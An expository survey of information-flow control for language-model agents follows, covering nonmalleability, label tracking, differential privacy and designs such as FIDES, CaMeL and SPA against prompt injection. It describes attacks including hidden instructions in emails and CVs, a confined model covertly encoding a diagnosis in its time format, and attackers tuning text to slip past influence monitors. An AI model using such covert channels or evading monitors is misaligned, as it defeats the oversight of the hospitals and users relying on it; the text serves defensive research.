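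Plain robustness is too strict for a program that both declassifies and endorses. It forbids a login page from giving different replies to two people who submit different guesses, which the page should do. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore compare the effect of two attacks on a declassification only if the attacks have led to the same trusted data up to that point. Likewise, they compare the effect of two secrets on an endorsement only if the public data has been the same so far. Nonmalleable information flow combines both requirements, and they proved that every program that passes their type system has this property.

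Kanniwadi and Myers consider this definition unnecessarily complicated, especially the part that excludes inept attacks. They say that an attacker mauls data by changing it in a way that may depend on other data, including secrets, as Bob did. For each property, they describe a limited attacker and require that a full attacker can achieve nothing more:

| Property | While the program runs, the limited attacker may read public data | The limited attacker may change untrusted data |
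|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | no | no |
| Robust declassification | yes | no |
| Transparent endorsement | no | only by supplying a value |
| Nonmalleable information flow | yes | only by supplying a value |

The insecure auction is malleable because Bob can't reliably bid one more than Alice if he is limited to naming a number. Inept attacks need no special treatment, since a limited attacker can do equally badly.

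The two definitions sometimes give different results. If the auctioneer ignored both bids and always announced 0, Bob's trick would gain him nothing, and the program would satisfy the new definition. It would still fail the 2017 definition because it contains the endorsement. A computer has checked Kanniwadi and Myers's proofs.

### Data that can be neither declassified nor endorsed

A program may declassify only trusted data and endorse only public data, so neither operation works on data that is both secret and untrusted. As a result, if a program passes the type system, changing its secret, untrusted input changes nothing that is public or trusted (Theorem 6.3 of the 2017 paper). Noninterference therefore still holds for such data, however many declassifications and endorsements the program contains.

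Further computation on secret, untrusted data produces only more secret, untrusted data, because that label is the top of the lattice. Using the data only in a condition doesn't avoid the problem, because the program can't downgrade anything in the branches that follow.

The older rules left a way around this. A program could endorse secret, untrusted data, which made it secret and trusted, and then declassify the result. Under Askarov and Myers's rules, the hospital could endorse the model's patient count and then declassify it, and the compiler would accept the program even if the count encoded the politician's diagnosis. The 2017 rules prevent this by rejecting the endorsement.

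Cecchetti and colleagues wrote about ordinary programs, so applying the theorem to a language model is an inference. The case for it is clearest with prompt injection. Once the model has read the researcher's email, the researcher may have influenced everything it writes. The researcher is not allowed to read the patient records, so any number the model bases on them is an opaque write, like Bob's bid.

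If the hospital instead doubts the model's own aims, the inference also needs the assumption that the model may be acting on an outsider's behalf. Without it, the hospital would treat the model as a separate party with no connection to the researcher. The theorem would then not apply, because the model was allowed to read the records and its output would pass the test for transparent endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues' label for the agent H amounts to assuming a possible link to an outsider, which seems right for a model that the hospital confines because it might collude with someone outside.

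Under the theorem, an honest model might still report the correct count without leaking anything, but the rules provide no way to distinguish that count from a coded message. To release something useful with a nonmalleable guarantee, the hospital has to change one of the labels by trusting the model, keeping the secrets from it, or endorsing its contribution before it is combined with the secrets.

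### Trusting the model

If the hospital trusts the model and everything the model reads, the count is secret and trusted, so the hospital may declassify it. The model can then use all its abilities on the records, including interpreting a doctor's free-text notes, allowing for spelling mistakes and judging borderline cases.

However, the model can't read anything from outside in the same conversation. A hospital doctor has to type in the criteria, and the model can't use letters from other clinics or forms that patients filled in, although these may contain the information the researcher needs.

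The larger problem is that a label records the hospital's decision to trust the model but provides no evidence that the model is trustworthy. If the decision is wrong, the type system will accept every leak.

### Keeping the secrets from the model

Output from a model that has never had access to the records is public and untrusted. It cannot reveal a patient's diagnosis, and the hospital may endorse it after a check. Such a model could draft the recruitment leaflet, summarise published research or write software for the hospital.

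The restriction has to cover every route by which the records could reach the model. For example, if the hospital trained the model on the records, the model's output may depend on them even if the current conversation contains none. The output may also depend on them through notes that the model saved during an earlier task.

With this guarantee, the hospital can't use the model for any task that requires knowledge of the patients. For example, the model can't count them, and endorsing its output doesn't change that.

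### Endorsing a query before it meets the records

The hospital can still get a count if the model writes only the query and trusted code does the rest. In the notation for checked endorsement, with R for the records and q for the query, the release program is

```
endorse(q) if permitted(q)
then reply := declassify(count(R, q))
else reply := "refused"
```

The labels change as follows:

| Step | Label of the result | Reason |
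|---|---|---|
| The researcher's email arrives. | public, untrusted | The researcher wrote it. |
| The model reads the email and writes q. | public, untrusted | The model has not seen the records. |
| Trusted code checks q and endorses it. | public, trusted | The query is public, and so is everything the check uses. |
| Trusted code computes count(R, q). | secret, trusted | This is the join of a public, trusted query and secret, trusted records. |
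| Trusted code declassifies the count. | public, trusted | The count is trusted, and no secret or untrusted data affects the decision to release it. |

This works because the program endorses the query before combining it with the records. It removes the untrusted label while the data is still public, then adds the secret records and removes the secret label while the data is trusted. The program never holds data that is both secret and untrusted.

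The check must not look at the records. Suppose permitted(q) refused any query that matched fewer than ten patients. Whether the program reached the declassification would then depend on a secret, and the type system would reject it. The hospital can enforce the minimum after endorsing the query, by making it part of the value to declassify:

```
reply := declassify(if count(R, q) ≥ 10 then count(R, q) else "refused")
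```

This also makes it explicit that a refusal releases information about the records.

A reviewer can use a theorem proved by Kanniwadi and Myers to identify what remains to be examined. If a program passes their type system, attackers can achieve no more than they could by supplying a value at each endorsement and reading the result of each declassification. For the hospital, this means the model and the researcher together can only choose permitted queries and read the replies. This holds even though a language model picks its words partly at random, because a random attacker is a mixture of predictable ones and the hospital's own program is deterministic. The theorem doesn't cover information leaked by the timing of replies or by whether the program finishes.

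The reviewer therefore has to decide whether the hospital would be willing to answer every query, and every series of queries, that the check permits. Nonmalleability doesn't help with that decision, because a program would still satisfy the definition if its check let through a query about the politician alone, or both halves of the two-count attack.

This arrangement limits the model less than if the hospital avoided the records altogether. The model can interpret a vaguely worded email, choose the right diagnosis codes and write a complicated query. It may also see earlier replies, which are already public, so it can propose broader criteria if a query matches nobody. But it can't look at a few sample records to see how doctors entered the data, and it can't read error messages that quote the records.

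In Yuan and colleagues' test, writing programs without seeing the numbers reduced accuracy even in school mathematics, where ordinary code does well. Free-text notes are harder, because count(R, q) can't search them. The hospital might ask an untrusted model to convert the notes into codes that trusted code could count. But the model would have read the notes, so the codes would be secret and untrusted, and so would any count based on them. The total would have the same label even if the model ran on each record separately and returned only a yes or no each time. The hospital would have to employ people to code the notes, use a model it trusts, or release the total without guaranteeing nonmalleability and rely on a limit on its capacity.

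An untrusted model that has read the records can still help if it can't affect the answer. Suppose the hospital publishes the largest number of kidney transplants it could arrange between its patients and their willing donors. The model proposes a set of matches and a proof that no larger set exists. Trusted code checks the proof and, if the proof is wrong, computes the number itself. The published number is the same whatever the model writes, so by Kanniwadi and Myers's definition the model has no influence to abuse. Their type system would still reject the program, so someone would have to prove separately that the model can't affect the number. The hospital would save computing time but couldn't reply sooner, because an early reply would reveal that the proof was correct, and the model could send a signal by choosing whether to give a correct proof.

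## Which label a model's answer should carry

A program can do very little with data that is both secret and untrusted, so it matters how quickly a model's answers get that label. Under the usual rule, they get it almost immediately, because each token a model writes can depend on every token before it, so the answer takes the join of all the labels in the context.

Suppose someone asks the hospital's model for the visiting hours, and a search tool puts ten documents into the context. Nine are public leaflets and the tenth is a patient's record. The hours are printed in one of the leaflets, but the answer is labelled secret because the patient's record is. If the model saves the answer as a note, every later conversation that loads the note becomes secret too. If one of the leaflets came from a stranger, the answer is also labelled untrusted. If one document in ten is secret, a random set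 of ten includes at least one secret document 65% of the time, and a set of 50 does more than 99% of the time.

Current agent systems use labels that may be stricter than necessary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives each response the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. The paper acknowledges that this may be too conservative. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that keeps one label for each file and one for everything that has entered the shell. The file labels and their restrictions persist between sessions.

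This caution is there because an answer that gives only the visiting hours can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. The model could write "2 pm to 8 pm" if the patient has HIV and "14:00 to 20:00" if not. This is an implicit flow like Denning's, and nobody can detect it by reading one answer.

The rule is also right more often than its critics suggest. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined prompts from 2,103 groups of open-source projects and found that only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Search results probably contain more irrelevant material than prompts a programmer wrote for one purpose.

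*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through language models an open problem. It suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each input, removing or changing inputs to see how the output changes, or studying the model's internals. Researchers have tried versions of all three.

### Answering again without the secret

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, which they revised in January 2026, look for documents that the model didn't need. With the ten documents, their method works as follows:

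1. The model writes an answer y from all ten.
2. The system calculates how likely the model would have been to write y from the nine public documents alone.
3. If y is still likely enough, the model writes a new answer y′ from those nine, and the system returns y′ with the label "public".

The test in the second step uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step. The record counts as unnecessary if

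perplexity(y | nine documents) − perplexity(y | ten documents) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the engineer sets. Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets, but the system doesn't need to try them all. With only two labels, the one alternative worth testing is to drop everything secret.

The safety of y′ doesn't depend on this test being accurate, because the model wrote y′ without the record and so the text can't contain anything from it. If the test wrongly treats the record as unnecessary, the only effect is a worse answer. A prompt injection in a discarded document can't affect the text of y′ either.

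The system still uses the record to decide whether to return y′. Suppose the model adds a warning about infection to its first answer only if the patient has an infectious disease. That answer would be unlikely without the record, so the test fails and the label stays secret. An outsider can then infer from the refusal that the patient is infectious. With two labels, the method can therefore leak up to one bit per question.

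The hospital can prevent the leak by deciding in advance that the answer must be public and always leaving the record out. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend this shortcut whenever the required label is known, though their reason is that it avoids the search. They consider the search more useful when nobody yet knows where an answer will go, as with an email that someone may later forward.

They built two versions. The first puts the documents in the prompt. The second keeps them in a separate store, finds passages similar to the current text, and mixes the next-token probabilities from those passages with the model's own. The baseline, introspection, asks the model which documents influenced it. The models were Llama-2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

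| Test | Measure | Documents in prompt (7B, 70B) | Separate store (7B, 70B) | Introspection (7B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details, 14 documents per question | Found exactly the right labels | 86%, 86% | 53%, 58% | 2%, 13% |
| News articles, reliable and unreliable | Improved the label where possible | 57%, 39% | – | – |
| Conversations with a tool-using agent | Improved the label where possible | 85%, 95% | – | 45%, 80% |

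The paper's main result, an improvement in more than 85% of cases, comes from the last row. The researchers wrote 40 conversations by hand, and the label could be improved in 20 of them, so the percentages represent 17 and 19 conversations. The improvement is over the label of the full context, not over introspection. The new answers were about as close to the reference answers as the originals were. This is encouraging, but the test is small and Llama-2 dates from 2023.

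On the news articles, about a fifth of the improved labels left out a source that the reference answer needed. Those answers were still safe but may have been incomplete. An attacker can also make the method less useful by adding distracting text that changes the first answer and prevents the system from improving its label.

Like any method that keeps the records from the model, regeneration can't help with questions that depend on those records, such as how many patients there are.

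### Geometric information flow

In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) at Columbia University try to measure the influence of each input inside the model. A language model first converts every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a little random noise to the embeddings of one passage and measure how much the next token reveals about the noise, a quantity they call geometric information flow. If the model's choice of token hardly changes, little information flows from the passage.

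Let U be the noise, with variance τ, and let Y be the next token. The quantity of interest is the mutual information I(U; Y), another name for the Shannon leakage about U from seeing Y. It is too expensive to compute exactly, so they approximate the model near the actual prompt by a simple channel with Gaussian noise, whose capacity has a formula:

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

Here I is the identity matrix, J describes how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the passage, and W converts that state into a score for each possible token. F describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to those scores.

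"Locally sound" means that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For very small disturbances of one particular prompt, the measure therefore doesn't underestimate the flow, except by a negligible amount. A computer has checked the proof. In practice they estimate the trace of M, which is cheaper to compute and also gives an upper bound on the formula.

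In the paper's main example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the hiring agent obeys. The measure attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's real criteria and 16 to the rest. These bits describe the response to small disturbances, so they aren't comparable to the capacity of a yes-or-no answer and can't be deducted from a release budget.

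Štorek and colleagues tested whether the measure could distinguish agent runs that broke a security policy from runs that didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the 50 most influential tokens, the measure averaged 0.91 and 0.92 across six models on two sets of prompt injections, but only 0.75 on privacy leaks. An older method that uses the model's attention scored lower on all three. The test assumed that the tokens belonging to the injection or the private data had already been identified.

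The measure worked well for shortening what a second model has to read. Judges shown only the most influential passages detected violations about as well as they did from the full transcript, scoring 0.97 to 1.22 times as high. On the two injection benchmarks, showing just one passage cut tokens by 63% to 73%.

### Influence scores and adversarial inputs

Xu and colleagues proved that an input can affect a model's answer even when the measured sensitivity to it is low, so low sensitivity isn't a reason to drop the input's label. Let u be 1 if a patient's record contains an HIV diagnosis and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives the answer "yes" a score of 20u and "no" a score of 0. When u is 1, the model says "yes" with near certainty, and its sensitivity to a small change in u is only about 0.00000004. But changing u to −1 changes the answer to "no", so the diagnosis determines the answer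 even though a local measure finds almost no influence.

Local soundness is consistent with this, because it covers only tiny changes and the step from 1 to −1 is large. Noninterference has to compare every pair of secrets. The failure occurs because the entries of the matrix F approach zero as the model becomes certain of its next token. Such certainty is common. For one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average probability left for other tokens was below 1%. On the most confident fifth of outputs from four models, the original Columbia measure scored 0.49 to 0.65 at separating inputs that mattered from inputs that didn't, which is close to chance. Adding up the flow over 32 tokens raised the score to between 0.63 and 0.75.

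Removing one passage at a time has a different weakness, because removing only one copy of a repeated secret changes nothing. With two extra copies of a value in the prompt, this method's score fell from at least 0.93 to between 0.54 and 0.69. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by removing all the secret documents together, so any copy that remains is in a public document and is already public.

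Xu and colleagues built Sightline, a system that uses attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. They proved that small changes to a passage can't affect a standard model's output if no later token attends to the passage. In practice every passage gets some attention, and they also constructed a case in which a decisive passage gets almost none. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used a passage, and it offers a statistical guarantee.

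Sightline sets its threshold using 999 groups of software projects. Each group supplies one input that did affect the output, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among these inputs. If new projects resemble the old ones, this guarantees that a real influence will fall below the threshold at most 1% of the time. At this setting, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test on an agent under attack, with a permitted miss rate of 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked risky actions with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 of the attackers' actions.

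That is useful evidence about ordinary software and known attacks, but it doesn't guarantee security against an adversary. The mathematics assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and an attacker chooses cases that don't. An attacker with a copy of the system can test documents on it and keep the ones it misses. Even an attacker who couldn't raise the chance of success above 1% per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Štorek and colleagues didn't test attackers who write their text to keep the measured influence low.

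A model that the hospital doesn't trust could also signal a diagnosis covertly, for example through its choice of time format. Three language models labelled Sightline's training data by reading each prompt and output and judging whether the output visibly reflected the input. They would be unlikely to notice such signals, so the 1% doesn't include them.

Influence scores can therefore help find suspicious passages or guess which documents aren't needed for an answer. To justify a less restrictive label against an adversary, the system has to withhold those documents and run the model again.

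### Secrets in the weights

The methods described so far label the documents in the context and ignore the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the hospital trains a model on its 1,000 patient records, strict label tracking makes every answer secret, including an answer to an empty prompt. Strict tracking of integrity likewise makes everything written by a model trained on web pages untrusted, because attackers could have written some of those pages.

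The simplest solution is to keep secrets out of training and supply them in the context, where they have labels. This gives up whatever the model could have learnt from the records as a whole.

A modular model keeps some of that benefit by storing what it learns from differently labelled data in separate components. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) uses a mixture of experts, a model in which only some components handle each input. Data from each security domain trains only one expert. The system answers each question using only the experts whose training data the user may see, and the answer carries the join of those experts' labels. The choice of experts must not depend on data the user may not see, or it could leak that data.

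The reported performance overhead was 1.9%. Access to the restricted data improved accuracy by 38% on text and by 44% to 62% on code. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to organisations that won't share their data at all. Each organisation trains its own expert alongside the same fixed public model, and the experts are combined afterwards. Adding them improved results by an average of 41% over the public model alone.

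Separation itself therefore seems to have little downside. The hospital loses more when it switches off its private expert to answer an outsider, because it then can't use anything that expert learnt. Modular models let the hospital tell which label an answer should carry, but they don't make the private knowledge releasable.

### Differential privacy as a release policy

Differential privacy does allow some release. It limits how much one person's data can affect what comes out. A randomised procedure A satisfies it, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

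P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the record has no effect on the result, which is noninterference for that record. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, seeing the result can multiply the odds of any guess about the record by at most e² ≈ 7.4. If people think there is a 1% chance that a politician has HIV, the result can raise this to at most 7%.

When A is a training procedure, its output is the model. The usual method calculates how each training example would change the weights, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. Anything later computed from the weights has the same guarantee, no matter how many questions people ask or what goals the model has learned. The hospital needs to trust the training code but not the model. The guarantee also limits what an attacker can achieve by planting one bad record.

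Training a model with differential privacy makes it much less useful. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained from scratch this way. Its privacy guarantee has ε = 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

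The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a diagnosis appears in ten sequences, the limit on the odds becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no protection. A hospital would have to treat everything about one patient as a single record. With only 1,000 patients, the noise needed to hide any one of them would probably obscure much of what the model could learn.

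Differential privacy works much better for the count itself. One patient can change a correct count by at most one, so trusted code can achieve a given ε (with δ = 0) by adding random noise averaging 1/ε in size. With ε = 0.5, the published count is off by two patients on average, and the odds of any guess about one patient change by a factor of at most 1.65. These figures hold even if the query describes only the politician.

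The same noise works for free-text notes if the untrusted model answers yes or no for each record separately and trusted code adds up the answers. As long as the model keeps no memory between runs and was never trained on the records, each patient can still change the total by at most one, even if the model's answers encode a hidden signal. The total still wouldn't be nonmalleable, but the hospital would have a numerical limit on what the total reveals about each patient, provided that every reply is sent at a fixed time. The limit weakens with each count released, because the values of ε add up. Five such counts allow a factor of 12, and twenty allow a factor of about 22,000.

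## Language-model agents that hide data and release typed values

An agent that reads a stranger's email or a patient's record in its main conversation gets a label that rules out most useful actions. Since 2023, engineers have designed agents in which a second model reads such data outside the main conversation. The main model gets back either nothing or a short value of a known type.

### The dual-model pattern

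Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two language models and an ordinary program he called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, and Willison assumed it could turn hostile at any moment. The controller carries out the privileged model's instructions and stores each result under a name.

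Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1, store the summary as $VAR2, and show $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so instructions hidden in the email never reach it.

Willison allowed one exception, in which a check by the controller serves as a release point for typed values. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and, if it is, pass it to the privileged model.

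He still called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. The user also reads the summary, which an attacker could use to persuade them to paste private data into the attacker's website.

### Labels and hidden variables in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adds labels to this pattern. Its planner is a language model that proposes a tool call, which an ordinary program runs, and receives the result before proposing the next call. FIDES treats the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted and public. Everything else gets its label from the tool that fetched it, with separate labels for individual fields if necessary.

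A confidentiality label in FIDES can list the people who may read the data. If Ann and Bo may read one document, and Bo and Cy may read another, only Bo may read text that draws on both. Integrity labels can be equally detailed, but the published tests used only the labels "trusted" and "untrusted".

When a result arrives, FIDES compares the label of each field with that of the conversation. If a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner may therefore see an email's arrival date, if the mail server wrote it, but not its contents.

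The planner can use a hidden variable in three ways:

- It can pass the variable to a tool unread.
- It can ask a quarantined model a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable.
- It can inspect the variable, which puts the contents into the conversation and adds their label to the conversation's label.

Before each tool call, FIDES checks a policy. A trusted-action policy allows the call only if both the conversation in which the planner chose it and the call's arguments are trusted. A permitted-flow policy allows the call to send data only if every recipient is already allowed to read it. Because FIDES labels the call and its arguments separately, a policy can also require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.

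In the tests, the agent could send an email or message if all its recipients were allowed to read it, or if the planner had decided to send it in a trusted conversation. The paper describes this policy as robust declassification, since a prompt injection can't trigger the release. But the tested version ignored the labels of the arguments. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague who wrote one of them. The colleague's email could tell the quarantined model to include a password from another email. The check would still pass, because the planner decided to send the summary before any model had read the emails, and the colleague would receive the secret they chose. The rule of Myers and colleagues prevents this by requiring trusted data as well as a trusted decision.

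The guarantee proved for FIDES, explicit secrecy, is also weaker than noninterference. Fix a sequence of tool calls, and let g(d) be the stored data after those calls if the data were d at the start. Explicit secrecy requires that

d₁ =public d₂ implies g(d₁) =public g(d₂),

where =public means that the two agree on all public data. The comparison fixes the sequence of calls, so it ignores what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. An agent that posts "done" in a public channel only if a patient has HIV would satisfy the definition. Ruling out such leaks would roughly mean that an agent could never write anything public after reading a secret, which the paper considers too restrictive.

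### Adding a type to the label

To let some hidden data back into the conversation, FIDES adds a type to each label. It orders the types by how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ one of a fixed list ⊑ free text

The planner specifies a type for the answer when it queries the quarantined model. The software that runs the model then uses constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would not fit the type. The answer's label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual label and μ is the type.

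A policy can now make exceptions for small types. For example, it can let an untrusted yes-or-no answer lead to a calendar entry but refuse untrusted text. The reasoning is that an attacker can't fit a new instruction into a yes-or-no answer. This exception endorses the answer, and a similar exception for secret data would declassify that data.

The type doesn't record how many answers the planner has seen. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so after 20 such answers the label still indicates one bit of influence, when there may have been 20 bits. Trident's budget avoids this problem.

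The exception also conflicts with the rules for nonmalleable information flow if the data is private. Those rules let a program endorse an answer drawn from public web pages, but not one drawn from someone's mailbox, because its contents are both secret and untrusted. A small type limits the size of the answer but not which data it may depend on.

The published tests of FIDES left out constrained decoding, and with it the exception for small types, because most of the test tasks didn't need it. The tests also hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was secret. The results therefore provide no evidence about how safe or useful small types are for releasing data.

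### One email task, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. Suppose three different people sent the emails, and only the user and the sender may read each one.

| Step | What the planner sees | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The planner fetches the three emails. | The name of a variable | untrusted, readable only by the user |
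| It asks the quarantined model whether anyone requests a meeting. | The name of a second variable | the same, with the type yes or no |
| It inspects the answer. | "Yes" | The conversation takes on the answer's label. |
| It asks the quarantined model for the time and the guests. | The name of a third variable | untrusted, readable only by the user, with free text |
| It calls the calendar tool with the third variable. | A confirmation or a refusal | The policy check decides. |

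Under a strict trusted-action policy, FIDES blocks the last call because the planner has received an untrusted "yes". A policy with an exception for yes-or-no answers allows the call.

The exception lets an attacker who wrote one of the emails control whether the event appears, which takes one bit. The attacker can also influence the time and the guests, because the quarantined model extracts them from the emails and the planner passes them on unread. The type limits the attacker's influence over which action the planner takes but not over the details of that action.

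If the calendar tool sends invitations, a permitted-flow policy adds some protection. Only the user may read details drawn from all three emails, so FIDES would not send them to a guest the attacker had added. It would also withhold them from the person who asked for the meeting, unless the planner had extracted them from that person's email alone.

### Plans written as code

CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, addresses a similar problem with arguments. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced it, and Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it fixes a flaw in his own pattern. In the paper's example, a user wants to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, so they can't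 change its plan. But the quarantined model has to find the address in them, and a planted line could make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent would then still follow the user's plan, but it would send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before the agent reads any data. In simplified notation, the plan for Bob's document is

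```
notes   := read_file("meeting notes")
address := quarantined("Bob's address", notes, type = email address)
title   := quarantined("document Bob wants", notes, type = text)
send_email(address, fetch(title))
```

An interpreter runs this program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. The address gets the same source tag as the notes. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy such as "the recipient must be a trusted address". If the address fails the check, the interpreter can ask the user. A type check alone wouldn't help, because the attacker's address is also a valid email address.

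This design also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model receives only the user's request, so it can run in the cloud while a smaller quarantined model reads the private files on the user's own computer.

The main burden is writing and maintaining policies for each tool. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, note that CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't, but the guarantee then depends on each policy being correct and complete. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that users who get too many approval requests may start to accept everything.

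### Which tasks each design can perform

Whether an agent can avoid reading the data depends on the task. Let T(d) be the set of sequences of actions (tool calls and a final response) that solve a task when the stored data is d. FIDES's designers call the task data-independent if

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection is over all possible d. In words, one fixed sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. Any other task is data-dependent. A fixed sequence may still contain variables, so an agent can forward an email it has never read.

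The table compares three designs on tasks from the paper, under the rule that only trusted inputs may lead to a tool call.

| Task | Ordinary planner | Planner with hidden variables only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the latest three emails to a colleague. | no | yes | yes |
| Send the colleague a summary of them. | no | no | yes, using the quarantined model |
| Create an event if someone asks for a meeting. | no | no | only with an exception for yes-or-no answers |
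| Carry out whatever is on a to-do list that others can edit. | no | no | no, if the items require consequential actions |

CaMeL can also do the first two tasks. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan can't depend on results that arrive while it runs, so CaMeL can't carry out a to-do list that the planner hasn't read. FIDES can read the list by inspecting the variable, but it then loses permission to take most actions. Losing that permission doesn't matter if the user only wants the list explained.

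### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging system Slack. Its attacks hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* classifies 26 of the tasks as needing only hidden variables, 51 as also needing a quarantined model, and 20, mostly in banking and Slack, as data-dependent.

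The FIDES tests combined each task with every attack goal in the same setting and assumed that the attacker knew which tools the agent had. To label the data, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Developers of a real deployment would have no such list of attacks and would have to decide by other means which fields an attacker could reach.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still inspect untrusted variables and follow instructions in them. With checks, no attack succeeded against either planner, so the security came from the checks. Hiding data in variables let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on.

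The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four settings.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, no checks | 61% | 78% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50% | 61% |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner using GPT-4o, and 16 points more using o1, a reasoning model. With checks off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names and often failed to use the quarantined model. Overall, security reduced task completion by 23 points, measured from an ordinary o1 planner with no checks to FIDES with checks.

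Many of the failures were intentional, because FIDES blocks payments once the planner has read an untrusted file, and several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as paying a bill. Some successes were lucky. In one task, the agent should change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner saw only amounts and dates, classified a large payment as suspicious, and changed the password without reading the untrusted descriptions.

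Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as saying that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues cite CaMeL and FIDES as evidence that such defences can reduce task completion by up to 30%.

GPT-4o and o1 are both from 2024, and later models do better. Kolluri and colleagues tested GPT-5. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to secure agents, because real products without those agents' checks ask a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted the approvals and the tasks an agent could finish without any.

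Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies. The planner has to give a reason before it inspects a variable, and it can ask the user to endorse the contents. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

| Agent using GPT-5 | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
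|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Much of FIDES's loss therefore came from planning without taking the rules into account, rather than from the rules themselves. But the benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed only 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. The extra planning also raised the cost per task with GPT-4o to 4 to 6 cents, compared with about 1 cent or less for the ordinary planner with checks. The approval figures assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every attack.

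AgentDojo has become less useful for measuring security. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left it out of their tests because frontier models now resist its attacks even without a defence. AgentDojo can still be used to measure how much useful work a defence prevents.

### SPA: no endorsement at all

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, shows the drawback of label checks when nothing can raise an integrity label. Its planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. A checker then works out the label of every value the plan would produce, taking conditions into account. If an untrusted answer determines whether the agent creates an event, SPA treats the call that creates it as untrusted, so it blocks leaks that explicit secrecy allows. The planner cannot try again after a rejection, so nobody can use the checker's replies to steer it towards a harmful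 plan.

SPA also keeps results from one request to the next. Suppose a user asks the agent on Monday to save an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker may have put a false account number or an instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday, the planner receives only a description of the saved invoice, and the invoice keeps its untrusted label. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA therefore rejects the payment, even if the invoice is genuine.

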